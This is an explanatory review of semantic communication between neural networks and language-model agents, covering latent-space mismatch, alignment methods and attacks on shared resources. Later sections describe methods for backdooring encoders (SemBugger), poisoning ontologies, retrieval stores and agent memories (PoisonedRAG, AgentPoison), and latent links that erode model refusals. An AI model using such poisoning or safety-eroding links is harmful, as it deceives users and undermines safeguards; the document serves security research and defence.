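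Suppose a car's network maps images of obstacles to points right of the vertical axis and images of clear road to points left of it, so the axis is its decision boundary. It would encode one particular obstacle as (0.8, 0.6). A roadside camera's network has learned the same arrangement rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so it encodes that obstacle as (−0.6, 0.8). The camera sends these two numbers to the car, and they arrive unchanged. Because the first number is negative, the car classifies the obstacle as clear road.

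A 30-degree rotation would have moved the point to (0.39, 0.92), still on the correct side. If the images are spread evenly around a circle, the car misreads half of them after a 90-degree rotation and all of them after a 180-degree rotation. Mismatch can therefore do more damage than noise, because strong noise only reduces the receiver to guessing, while a rotation moves every point the same way and can make the receiver wrong more often than right.

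In *Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024) trained two pairs of agents on a treasure hunt. Each pair has an observer, which sees a grid and sends a point on a plane, and a scout, which responds by moving right, down, left or up. Both pairs trained under the same conditions and solved the game, but they divided the plane among the four moves differently. A scout that listens to the other pair's observer moves correctly only when the point falls in a region that both pairs assign to the same move.

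### Semantic channel equalization

Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2023), in *Semantic Channel Equalizer*, turned this picture into a measure of mismatch and a way to repair it. They treat a language as a partition of the vector space, meaning a division into non-overlapping regions that each carry one meaning. They call the regions atoms. In the car's language the atom for "obstacle" is the right half of the plane, and in the camera's it is the upper half. The measure is the share of a sender's atom that ends up in the receiver's atom with the same meaning:

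ρ(T) = μ(points of P that T moves into Q) / μ(P)

P is the sender's atom, Q is the receiver's matching atom, and μ is the probability that a message falls in a region. T is any transformation applied to the vector between sender and receiver. With no transformation, ρ measures how well the two languages already agree, from 0 (the receiver misreads everything) to 1 (it misreads nothing). For "obstacle", the sender's upper half of the plane and the receiver's right half overlap in one quarter of the plane, which is half of P, so ρ is 0.5. If T turns every vector 90 degrees clockwise, ρ rises to 1.

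One rotation is rarely enough for real networks, because each atom may need to move differently. Sana and Calvanese Strinati therefore learn a separate transformation for each of the sender's atoms, consisting of a matrix multiplication and a shift. They fit it to sample vectors from the sender's atom and the receiver's matching atom using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one cloud of points onto another with the least total movement. A transformed vector only has to land inside the right region, not on its exact counterpart. To send an image, the transmitter estimates how likely the image is to belong to each atom, picks the transformation with the lowest risk of a misreading, and sends the transformed vector.

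The test used randomly coloured pictures of digits. One transmitter and receiver, trained together to name the digit, got 78.4% right, and another pair, trained to tell odd from even, got 94.4% right. When the first pair's transmitter sent to the second pair's receiver over an error-free link, accuracy fell to 40.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the transformations, it reached 90%, even on a link with noise as strong as the signal. A small neural network used as a single transformation did about 30 points worse at that noise level, and larger networks never exceeded 88%.

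The two pairs had learned different tasks as well as different coordinates, so the fall to 40.4% doesn't measure the effect of coordinates alone.

The repair also preserves only the distinctions that the atoms capture. *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* (Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati, 2024) returned to the treasure hunt, where two moves are often equally good. The earlier method had drawn one atom for each best move. The new method grouped positions by the agents' scores for all four moves, which produced eight natural clusters, four for single best moves and four for ties. It worked better than the earlier method with eight atoms, but worse with four or six. With four, no single move had its own atom, so the transmitter could not tell the scout to go only left.

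### Relative representations

Moschella and colleagues found a way to avoid estimating a transformation. Both networks encode the same set of examples, called anchors, and then describe every other item by its similarity to them:

r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, aₖ))

Here x is a network's vector for the item, and a₁ to aₖ are the same network's vectors for the anchors. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which stays the same if the whole space rotates, flips or changes scale.

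Suppose the car's network encodes two anchor images as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The camera's network, whose encodings are rotated 90 degrees, encodes them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The obstacle's similarities to the two anchors are 0.8 and 0.6 in both networks, so the camera can send those numbers and the car can read them. The method depends on the angles between items being about the same in both networks. This was roughly true of two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between their vectors for the same word was 0.01, and it rose to 0.86 when Moschella and colleagues described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words.

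They then connected encoders to classifiers trained with other encoders. The table shows their results beside those of the digit experiment. Their results are F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses and have a maximum of 100, while the digit results are accuracy percentages.

| Source | Task and models | Matched | Mismatched | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana and Calvanese Strinati | Odd or even digit, small image networks | 94.4 | 40.4 | About 90, on a noisy link |
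| Moschella and colleagues | Type of question (TREC), four language models of the BERT family | 91.7 | 21.5 | 75.9 |
| Moschella and colleagues | Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBpedia), same four models | 98.6 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Moschella and colleagues | Good or bad review, Spanish encoder with English classifier | 91.5 | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| Moschella and colleagues | 20 image categories (CIFAR-100), two vision transformers | 93.2 | 6.2 | 81.4 |
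| Moschella and colleagues | 1,000 image categories (ImageNet), same two transformers | 80.9 | 0.07 | 44.7 |

The mismatched image scores are about what guessing would give with 20 or 1,000 categories. Repair recovered most of the loss on the easier tasks but only about half of it on ImageNet. It was also unreliable on the encyclopedia task, where the repaired score had a standard deviation of 21 points. Matched models, which need no repair, scored slightly lower on the question task with relative vectors (88.1) than with ordinary ones (91.7).

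Moschella and colleagues also paired encoders with the wrong decoders and had them reconstruct images, which shows what a user would see when one system misreads another. They used a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that points throughout its vector space decode to usable images. The mismatched decoders produced pictures that made sense but were wrong, so a user would not be alerted to the error as they would be by a garbled picture.

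Their method requires a receiver trained on relative vectors from the start. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement. The receiver searches its own space for the vector whose similarities to its own anchors best match the numbers it received, then passes that vector to its existing decoder. The experiments used ready-made image encoders on 200 categories of small pictures. Accuracy rose with the number of anchors, and anchors drawn from clusters of similar images nearly always beat random ones. One receiver sometimes did better with a stronger foreign encoder than with its own.

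Another option is to learn a single map from examples that both ends encode, called semantic pilots. Pandolfo, Fiorellino and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Alignment for AI-Native MIMO Semantic Communications*, connected a small vision transformer, which produces 384 numbers per image, to a receiver that expects 768 and so could not accept the sender's vectors without a map. With a neural network as the map, the receiver classified nearly 90% of images correctly into ten categories, although the link carried only two complex numbers per image. The neural network's performance depended heavily on the number of pilots, which ranged from 420 to 42,000, while a simpler linear map was less sensitive.

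Hüttebräucker, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) expect mismatch to be normal where devices come from different manufacturers, who may be unwilling to share models or training data (*RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*). Pilots do not require this sharing because they can come from a public dataset and do not need labels.

### Language models that exchange internal states

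Agents built on language models normally send each other text, which is slow to generate and discards much of what the sender computed. Some newer designs pass internal vectors instead. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) sends the model's last-layer hidden states through a trained adapter. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) transforms and merges key-value caches, the stored intermediate results that a model uses to compute its next token, and reports higher task performance than with text. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), text took 5.1 to 8.8 times as long as the fastest cache method. Different language models can have incompatible tokenizers and vocabularies as well as incompatible hidden spaces. *XBridge* (2026) lists all three and treats the correct recovery of names as a separate problem.

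Most of this work measures how well the finished system performs, not how much meaning is lost without alignment. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, come closest to measuring the loss. All their agents run the same model, but a mismatch remains because the model's final hidden states lie in a different region from the token embeddings that it takes as input. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the hidden states are also about 140 times as long. StateBridge rotates the states to match the embeddings, rescales them, and moves each one slightly towards the nearest token. These are the average scores on five benchmarks:

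| What the next agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, rotated and adjusted | 82.4 |
| Text | 78.9 |
| Hidden states, with an unrestricted linear map instead of the rotation | 74.9 |
| Nothing (a single agent works alone) | 71.6 |
| Random noise | 48.8 |

Sending random noise was much worse than sending no message. Noise is only a stand-in for a mismatched message, though, because Peng and colleagues did not test unaligned hidden states.

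The linear map lost 7.5 points, although it can fit individual vectors more closely than a rotation can. Peng and colleagues explain that the map distorts the distances between vectors, which carry much of the meaning. Hüttebräucker and colleagues similarly found that, with anchors, a smaller error in the recovered vector did not always mean better classification. Engineers therefore can't judge whether a message kept its meaning just by measuring how far its vector is from the intended one.

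An alignment method that works for one model may also fail for another. LatentMAS, an earlier method that shares caches, averaged 80.0 with Qwen3-4B, slightly above text. With OLMo3-7B, a model from another family, it averaged 55.1, compared with 73.9 for text. Peng and colleagues suspect that differences in layer structure are the cause.

Some evidence indicates that language models are more compatible than these results suggest. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Ramesh and Li, who inserted one frozen model's activations directly into another. Their method needed no trained parameters and worked better than debate in text. The paper also mentions the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models' representations converge. But *Vision Wormhole* (2026) notes that Ramesh and Li's method has an optional alignment matrix for each pair of models,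 which would be unnecessary if the representations had fully converged.

### Tampering with the map

Each of these repairs adds a shared resource, whether a set of transformations, a list of anchors or a trained link. Someone who alters that resource can change how the receiver interprets every later message without touching either model. The attacker in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) also leaves the encoder and decoder intact, but replaces vectors in transit and so has to tamper with each message. Message authentication would expose that tampering, but not a change to the shared resource.

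Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, attacked such a map directly. They connected safety-trained language models in three arrangements, using small trained links that convert one model's hidden states into another's input, and left the models themselves unchanged. They scored how far each system complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 100, and tested its accuracy on ordinary problems. The table shows averages across the three arrangements.

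| Connection between the models | Compliance with harmful requests | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6.7 | 63.5% |
| Links trained normally | 27.9 | 67.2% |
| Links trained on data of which a tenth was harmful | 58.2 | 46.7% |
| Links that an attacker optimised directly | 76.9 | 71.0% |

The links weakened refusals even without an attack. In the two-model system, the receiver began its answers to harmful requests with a refusal 84% of the time when it received text, but only 29% of the time when it used a normally trained link. The links were trained on mathematics, and Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that this training rewarded completing the task but not preserving refusals. Evidently, a link that works for one task can damage other behaviour that its designers didn't test.

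The most effective attack was also the hardest to notice from ordinary performance, because accuracy on mathematics rose, although accuracy on difficult science questions fell slightly, from 36.4% to 33.6%. An attacker also doesn't need to corrupt every link. In a chain of three models, corrupting only the last link with another version of the attack raised compliance to 70.0, compared with 67.0 for corrupting both links. Retraining the links for safety reduced average compliance across all the attacks from 70.3 to 4.8, again without changing the models.

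These results show that the map can make a receiver more willing to comply, but not that an attacker can use it to replace one chosen meaning with another. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason to think an attacker could. Removing, shuffling or replacing the hidden message between two agents changed a fixed receiver's output in the predicted direction, so the receiver acts on the specific content. However, that experiment altered the messages and did not change the adapter that translates them.

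No published experiment seems to have tested attacks on anchors or pilots, so their weaknesses have to be inferred from how the methods work. Suppose an attacker swaps the two anchors in the car's list. For an obstacle at (0.8, −0.6) in the car's coordinates, the camera sends the similarities 0.8 and −0.6. The car matches those numbers to the wrong anchors, recovers the point (−0.6, 0.8) and reads a clear road. The earlier obstacle at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which the car still reads as an obstacle. A swapped codebook entry affects only the messages that use it, whereas every relative vector uses every anchor. With 300 anchors, swapping two would probably make little difference, so an attacker would have to alter many. Systems that use few anchors to save bandwidth should be easier to attack.

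Giving both ends the same altered anchor images should do much less harm, because both networks still measure similarity to the same images. But in the method of Hüttebräucker and colleagues, the transmitter's encoder determines which images serve as anchors, so a compromised transmitter could choose images that barely distinguish obstacles from clear roads. Both ends would then lose that distinction. Receivers trained on relative vectors are more vulnerable, because any change of anchors after training changes what their inputs mean.

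Pilots depend on correct pairing. If an attacker reorders one end's copy of the public dataset so that obstacles line up with clear roads, training will produce a translation that maps one to the other. The training procedure has no labels that would reveal the error, and a consistent swap might even fit the data well. Moschella and colleagues found that anchors tolerate accidental imperfections. Their Spanish encoder scored 78.5 with anchor sentences from Wikipedia, compared with 82.8 with machine-translated reviews. But the Wikipedia anchors still paired sentences with roughly the same meaning, whereas an attacker would choose pairs with different meanings.

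## Simulated attacks on the shared knowledge of semantic communication links

Several teams have simulated attacks on other kinds of shared resource, mainly ontologies and jointly trained neural networks, and reported large damage. One simulation made clear speech almost unintelligible, but it ran three attacks at once. In another, receivers output an image of the attacker's choosing in more than 99% of attempts, but the attacker controlled the training.

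### False triples in a shared ontology

In July 2026, Tahenni and colleagues published a MATLAB simulation of speech transmission over a future mobile network. A neural network encodes recordings of people reading audiobooks, and an error-correcting code protects the encoded speech as it crosses a simulated radio channel. The shared resource is a graph based on Freebase, a public collection of general facts, with 12,450 entities and 48,200 triples. The attacker corrupts 15% of the triples, or about 7,230, by replacing existing links, so the graph loses true relations and gains false ones. Both endpoints rely on the same graph, so the corruption is common to both.

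Two other attacks, neither of which alters the ontology, run at the same time. Context injection makes small, carefully chosen changes to the input before it reaches the encoder. Reward manipulation adds random noise to the feedback a routing program uses to learn where to send traffic.

Tahenni and colleagues measured the combined damage in three ways. The bit error rate is the share of bits that are wrong. PESQ is a standard estimate of how listeners would rate speech. Its maximum score is 4.5, and the study treats 2.5 as the lowest acceptable score. The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the strength of the speech with the strength of the errors in it. A drop of 10 decibels means the same speech contains ten times as much distortion.

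| Simulated channel | Wrong bits per million, before and after | PESQ, before and after | Signal-to-distortion ratio, before and after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (AWGN) | 0.53 → 870 | 4.2 → 1.8 | 24.5 → 11.2 dB | 13.3 dB |
| Reflections, no direct path (Rayleigh) | 39 → 3,800 | 3.9 → 1.3 | 19.8 → 7.4 dB | 12.4 dB |
| Reflections and a direct path (Rician) | 1.9 → 1,100 | 4.1 → 2.1 | 22.3 → 14.6 dB | 7.7 dB |

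The abstract gives the largest loss as 12.4 decibels, which the text attributes to the Rayleigh channel, but the figures for the noise-only channel show a loss of 13.3 decibels. Tahenni and colleagues also report that the defence cut bit errors on the noise-only channel by a factor of 99.4, but their own figures, 870 and 4.9 per million, give a factor of about 178. These errors don't change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

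### The four-part defence

The proposed defence has four modules. A detector catches 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 3.8% of clean traffic. An autoencoder then reconstructs the flagged signals. An ontology filter removes suspect triples, and a reward limiter caps the feedback that the routing program receives.

The ontology filter works in two stages. First it applies fixed rules, such as discarding triples with a confidence score of 0.85 or lower. Then a graph neural network flags triples that fit badly into the surrounding graph. The filter's F1 score for finding false triples is 94.3%. If it makes about the same number of each kind of error, it misses roughly 410 of the 7,230 false triples and wrongly deletes about 410 true ones.

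At the reported speed of 1,200 triples per millisecond, the ontology check would take about 40 milliseconds to cover the whole graph, but the network allows only five milliseconds for all processing. In live use, the filter could check only new triples, or those relevant to the current message.

Tahenni and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the autoencoder's output can move, and use it to derive a minimum speech quality. The proof covers small changes to the input and does not apply to false triples. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully cover context injection either. The proof assumes that the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) is at most 0.05, but the simulated attack may change every value by 0.05. For one second of audio with 16,000 samples, the overall change could be up to 126 times that limit.

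### How much harm the false triples did

Because the three attacks always run together, the study never measures the ontology attack alone. The nearest evidence is an ablation, an experiment that switches the modules of the defence on and off. These results are for the Rayleigh channel:

| Active modules | Wrong bits per million | PESQ | Signal-to-distortion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,800 | 1.3 | 7.4 dB |
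| Ontology filter only | 3,100 | 1.4 | 8.1 dB |
| Reward limiter only | 2,800 | 1.5 | 9.1 dB |
| Detector only | 2,100 | 1.6 | 9.8 dB |
| Autoencoder only | 940 | 2.3 | 14.2 dB |
| Detector and autoencoder | 380 | 2.8 | 16.7 dB |
| Detector, autoencoder and ontology filter | 120 | 3.0 | 18.1 dB |
| All four | 41 | 3.2 | 19.0 dB |
| No attack | 39 | 3.9 | 19.8 dB |

The ontology filter alone helps least by every measure, recovering only 0.7 of the 12.4 decibels lost. The detector and autoencoder, which do not change the ontology, together recover 9.3 decibels. This suggests that context injection caused most of the damage to the speech.

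The filter looks more useful once the detector and autoencoder are active, when it removes about two-thirds of the remaining bit errors and adds 1.4 decibels. The false triples may therefore do some harm that the larger damage from context injection hides when the filter works alone. Tahenni and colleagues conclude that the filter is essential because it raises PESQ from 2.8 to 3.0, the level they require for intelligible speech. This fits the table, but the improvement measures the value of one module in one combination, and the harm done by the attack could be larger or smaller.

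They say that removing any one of the three attacks reduces the total damage, but give no figures for this. A later table lists context injection and graph poisoning separately, with the full defence switched on, but both rows have exactly the same bit error rate and speech quality as the combined attack. This would be very unlikely if the results came from separate runs. Three runs without any defence, one for each attack, would have shown how much damage each attack does alone.

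### Why an ontology attack would cause bit errors

Zhang and colleagues note that semantic systems can fail while bit error rates stay within acceptable bounds. It is therefore odd that Tahenni and colleagues use bit errors as a main measure of damage, and odder that the bit error rate rises a hundredfold or more.

Tahenni and colleagues say that poisoning "corrupts the semantic reasoning chain", but they don't explain how a false relation between two Freebase entities would alter a recording of an audiobook. In their equations, the encoder takes the source data, the channel adds fading and noise, and the decoder works from the received signal. The knowledge graph does not appear in any of these steps, and the error-correcting code relies on parity checks that don't involve the ontology.

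Two explanations are plausible. Bit errors may have been counted after the receiver reconstructed the speech, by comparing the output file with the original. A misunderstanding would then show up as wrong bits, but so would a harmless rewording, which would make the bit error rate a poor measure of meaning. Alternatively, the corrupted knowledge may have led the routing program to choose worse paths, causing real transmission errors. The ontology attack would then work by damaging the link, so it would not be the kind of attack that passes every channel check.

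This matters for the detector because its warning signs include the bit error rate, speech quality and signal distortion. An attacker who only altered the ontology might leave all three unchanged. The detector also compares the distribution of features and the meaning of the output with what it expects. Those checks might still work, but the reported detection rate of 96.2% was measured on context injection. *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) recommends measuring attack success, the loss in task performance and the distortion of meaning, as well as communication errors. A suitable test for a poisoned ontology would be to ask the receiver questions whose answers depend on the altered triples.

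### A backdoor with several outputs

SemBugger, the attack in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*, alters a different shared resource, the parameters of a jointly trained encoder and decoder used to send images. The paper calls these parameters "shared knowledge", and there is no separate store with entries that someone could inspect. This usage is common in the field. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also counts AI models and data samples as the semantic knowledge base.

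The attacker first chooses several target images. A neural network then generates a faint noise pattern, the trigger, for each picture that the attacker wants to corrupt. With four targets, adding the pattern at a quarter of its full strength makes the receiver output the first target, half strength produces the second, and so on:

altered picture = original picture + (k/T) × trigger

Here T is the number of targets and k is the index of the one the attacker wants. The system learns this mapping during training. The training objective preserves ordinary transmissions, keeps the trigger hard to see, and separates the encodings of altered and unaltered pictures.

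The SemBugger researchers attacked five communication systems on four image datasets. In the standard tests, they poisoned 20% of the training pictures and compressed each picture to a quarter of its size. They used either a clear channel, with a signal about 300 times as strong as the noise (25 decibels), or a noisy one, with a signal about three times as strong (5 decibels).

| Test | Attack success rate |
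|---|---|
| Standard settings, clear channel | Over 99.9% |
| Standard settings, noisy channel | 94–98% |
| 5% of training pictures poisoned, clear channel | About 50% |
| 5% of training pictures poisoned, noisy channel | About 30% |
| Pictures compressed to a twelfth, clear channel, one system | 88–93% |
| Only a sixteenth of the trigger added, clear channel, one system | 91% |

Stronger compression slightly weakens the attack, presumably because less of the trigger survives encoding. Ordinary pictures lost between 0.5 and 2.2 decibels of quality on the clear channel. A classifier's accuracy on digits received over the noisy channel fell by less than one percentage point, so routine performance tests would probably not reveal the backdoor.

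The paper defines an attack as successful if the output's similarity to a target is no more than three standard deviations below the average for ordinary outputs. At least 90% of ordinary outputs would pass that test, whatever the distribution. Yet the paper reports a 0% success rate for clean systems, so the experiments presumably used another threshold, perhaps three standard deviations above the average. Even then, an output could pass by resembling the target unusually closely without being a good copy. The near-perfect success rates show that the trigger reliably changes the output, but not how faithfully the receiver reproduces the chosen image.

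The attacker also needs a lot of access. SemBugger changes the training objective as well as the data, which could be done by a dishonest company that trains the system for a customer, or by someone who modifies the system afterwards. An outsider who slipped false pictures into an honest company's dataset could not change the objective, so the 50% success rate with 5% poisoning does not apply to them. After deployment, the attacker must still add the trigger to the sender's pictures.

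Another backdoor avoids that last step by using something already in the scene as the trigger. Naqvi and Sohn, in *A study on cyber attack targeted for semantic communication systems*, describe an attack by Xu and colleagues (2024) on images sent by connected vehicles. The system learns to remove chosen features, such as road signs or people, and leave the rest of the picture intact. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on street scenes, with no loss in the usual measure of image quality. That measure averages errors over the whole picture, so a small missing pedestrian has little effect on it.

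### A defence that adds noise

The SemBugger paper proposes a simple defence called semantic smoothing. The sender adds random noise to each picture before encoding it, which masks the faint trigger. Noise on the radio channel doesn't have this effect, because the encoder has already responded to the trigger by then. With this defence, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on every system and dataset, on both channels. Ordinary pictures lost at most 0.49 decibels of quality.

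The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25. If the receiver's output is the average over all possible noise patterns, then

largest change in any output pixel ≤ √(2/(πσ²)) × size of the trigger

The size of the trigger is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25, the multiplier is about 3.2, so a trigger of size 0.1 can change no output pixel by more than 0.32. Once the trigger's size reaches about 0.31, the limit is 1, so any pixel could change from black to white and the guarantee rules out no change. In a 784-pixel digit image, changing each pixel by about 1.1%, or three of the 256 grey levels, is enough to reach that size.

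A second theorem directly covers whether the attack succeeds. It uses p, the probability that a noisy copy of the original picture does not produce one of the attacker's targets. If the trigger's size is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell-curve distribution function, most noisy copies of the altered picture won't produce a target either. For p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58, equivalent to changing every pixel of a digit image by about 2%. The experiments suggest that a larger trigger may also fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

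Noise of this strength would reduce a picture's quality to about 12 decibels before transmission, compared with 31 decibels or more for the clean outputs on the clear channel. The measured loss is small, so either the system removes most of the noise or the receiver averages many noisy copies. Each copy must pass through the encoder, the channel and the decoder, so averaging 100 copies would require 100 transmissions, which is hard to justify in a system designed to save bandwidth.

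It is unclear how well the defence would work against a trigger that is a visible object, such as a pedestrian. Noise that hides a faint pattern will not hide something that large, and the guarantee covers only much smaller changes to the image.

### Attacks that exploit intact shared knowledge

Some studies with "shared knowledge" in the title do not alter that knowledge. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Shared Knowledge Interpretation in Semantic Communications* (2025), Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues attack a text system whose encoder uses embeddings from the language model BERT. The attacker uses the model's internal details to find small changes to the input that make the receiver misinterpret it. Naqvi and Sohn report that this lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely the output's wording matches a reference, from 0.72 to 0.46 on a set of short English sentences. Adversarial training,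 in which the system is trained on such attacks, only partly restored the score.

The attack depends on what the endpoints share but doesn't change the embeddings, so checking them for tampering would find nothing. The same would be true if an attacker replaced the transmitted vector. The harm also ends when the attacker stops altering inputs, whereas a false ontology entry keeps causing errors until someone removes it.

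*Where to Defend?* (2026) compares similar attacks at three points inside a text transmitter. Without a defence, the BLEU score was about 0.71 after changes at the embedding stage and about 0.10 after changes at the encoder. Adversarial training at the point of attack raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.64, but lowered the scores for unaltered text by 0.09 and 0.26. Training at the third point, the channel encoder, had almost no effect on either score.

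Other evidence suggests that semantic links resist small crafted changes better than researchers had assumed. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that they can outperform classical links, which handle compression and error correction separately. Training with noise makes the decoder smooth, meaning that a small change in the signal can cause only a limited change in the output. This helps against interference, but it doesn't stop an attacker who trains the network to respond to a trigger, as SemBugger did successfully against systems of the same general design. It also doesn't help when the ontology is false and the signal is unchanged.

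### Poisoned knowledge bases and shared decoders

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a machine or other physical object that receives data from the original. *A Survey on Digital Twins* (2023) gives an example of how an attacker could mislead a twin by poisoning its knowledge base. A device sends its twin information about apples, the fruit, but the attacker has filled the knowledge base with facts about digital products, so the twin interprets the message as being about Apple, the company.

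Every added fact can be true. Suppose the knowledge base has 90 entries in which "apple" means the fruit and ten in which it means the company, and that the twin bases its prior on these counts, giving odds of 9 to 1 for the fruit. If the attacker adds 800 genuine facts about the company's products, the odds become 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the rest of a message about the fruit would then have to favour that meaning by more than 9 to 1 for the twin to read it correctly. Checking each entry for truth would not reveal the attack, though a sudden increase in entries on one subject might.

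The attack in *Manipulating Digital Twin Networks by Poisoning Semantic Knowledge Base* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025), a communications conference paper, alters the knowledge base, as the ontology attack does. SemBugger instead corrupts the encoder and decoder.

Attackers can also poison knowledge that many devices build together. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense* (2024) considers clients that jointly train one decoder without revealing their data. A malicious client trains on poisoned pictures and sends the resulting update. If the other participants accept it, the update damages the decoder that everyone uses, which is common corruption. The other participants can't inspect the client's pictures, so they have to judge the update by its effects. Even inspection could fail against clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker subtly alters the pictures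 but labels them correctly.

The study's attacker uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find ways to reduce the decoder's accuracy without triggering the detector. A second network generates poisoned examples using this strategy, and the detector trains on them. In simulations with three image datasets, this detector protected accuracy better than five existing methods. The approach is older than SemBugger and the ontology attack, but it models the attacker more realistically, because attackers usually try to get around a detector.

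### What the simulations leave untested

Simulations let researchers repeat an attack under many conditions without endangering a real network. Tahenni and colleagues, for example, averaged their results over 1,000 random channel conditions at each signal strength. Such tests can measure the damage from altered knowledge, but not how likely an attacker is to gain access to that knowledge, because the simulated attacker has access from the start.

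None of these simulations deliberately gives the two endpoints different knowledge. The endpoints share the Freebase graph, the trained encoder and decoder, and the joint decoder, so corrupting any of these affects both endpoints. Mismatch injection remains almost untested on semantic links, although Guo and colleagues named deliberate desynchronization as a threat in 2024.

Feng and colleagues built a camera system that would suit such a test. The camera deletes facts that its rules imply, and the server uses its own copy of the rules to restore them. If an attacker changes the rule at both ends, so that "sitting on" implies "under" instead of "on", the camera's rules no longer imply that the mug is on the desk. The camera therefore sends that fact, and the server ends up with both the true relation and the false one. If the attacker changes only the server's copy, the camera deletes "on"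 as usual and the server never restores it. The server then has the false relation without the true one to contradict it. Four runs, all of which could use a perfect radio link, would separate these effects: one with no change, one with the rule changed at both ends, one with it changed only at the camera, and one with it changed only at the server.

Both the attack and the defence might behave differently on real equipment. Tahenni and colleagues measured a delay of 4.7 milliseconds for their defence on a powerful graphics processor, just within the five-millisecond limit. They estimate a delay of 21.5 milliseconds on a phone's chip, so they propose running the ontology filter and autoencoder at the base station. The base station would then check the phone's shared knowledge, which offers little protection if the attacker controls the base station or the ontology server connected to it.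 They have not yet tested this arrangement on hardware.

The test of an attacker who adapts is also limited. The attacker knows that the filter rejects triples with a confidence score of 0.85 or less, and gives the false ones a score of 0.87. This reduces the filter's detection rate from 94.3% to 79.3%, which would leave about 1,500 of the 7,230 false triples in the graph. PESQ falls from 3.2 to 2.8, below the required 3.0. The attacker doesn't try to fool the graph neural network, the only remaining stage of the filter. A more determined attacker would choose false triples that fit naturally into the graph, and might need far fewer than 7,230 if each one concerned something the receiver was about to look up.

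## Experiments on poisoned retrieval stores, knowledge graphs and agent memories

A language model that answers from a retrieval store reads only a few entries per question, so an attacker who can guess the question needs to plant only a few false entries. In one experiment, five planted texts in a store of 2.7 million produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Attacks on knowledge graphs and agent memories have also reached high success rates, but these can fall sharply when the store already holds genuine entries on the same subject or when later tasks have little to do with the planted item. Nearly all of these experiments corrupt a store that every reader uses, and very few alter one agent's knowledge while leaving another's intact.

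### The two conditions for a planted text

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a model answer from documents outside its training data. It has four steps:

1. An encoder converts every text in the store into an embedding in advance.
2. When a question arrives, an encoder converts it into an embedding too.
3. A retriever picks the k texts whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A common choice for k is five.
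4. The language model receives the question together with those texts and writes an answer.

The fetched texts serve as the model's prior for that one question. A planted text works only if the retriever fetches it and the model then follows it:

attack success rate = P(fetched) × P(model follows it, if fetched)

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They built each planted text from two parts. One part repeated the question, and the other asserted the false answer, for example that Tim Cook had become chief executive of OpenAI. They also tested each part alone. These results are for Google's PaLM 2 model and a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts, with five planted texts per question:

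| Planted text | Share of planted texts fetched | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

With GPT-4, the combined text succeeded 97% of the time on the same store, 93% on a store of 5.2 million texts and 92% on one of 8.8 million. The attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or the model.

The size of the store gave little protection, because few genuine texts resemble a question as closely as a copy of it does. The set-up also favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question and the retriever fetched five, of which on average 4.8 were the attacker's, so the model rarely saw a genuine text that contradicted the false ones. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question, and all the questions had short factual answers.

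*AgentPoison* (2024) applied the idea to agents by poisoning the stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of each store and reduced performance on ordinary requests by less than 1%. They took effect only when a request contained a chosen trigger, so the backdoor was in the store instead of in the model. The attacker needs to write to the store directly and to get the trigger into other people's requests. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that attackers often can't do either.

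### Fewer planted texts and newer models

Later attacks used fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. This limit makes the generation condition harder to meet, because genuine texts can fill the remaining retrieval slots.

The retrieval condition has become easier to meet in some tests. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses the same three datasets as Zou and colleagues, but its main experiments index only the genuine passages linked to the 100 test questions. The stores therefore hold 115–127 passages from the first dataset, 200 from the second and 9,139 from the third. In the two smaller stores, each question has only one or two genuine passages, so a planted text has almost no competition. A separate experiment in the study adds background documents, which makes it a better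 guide to a real store.

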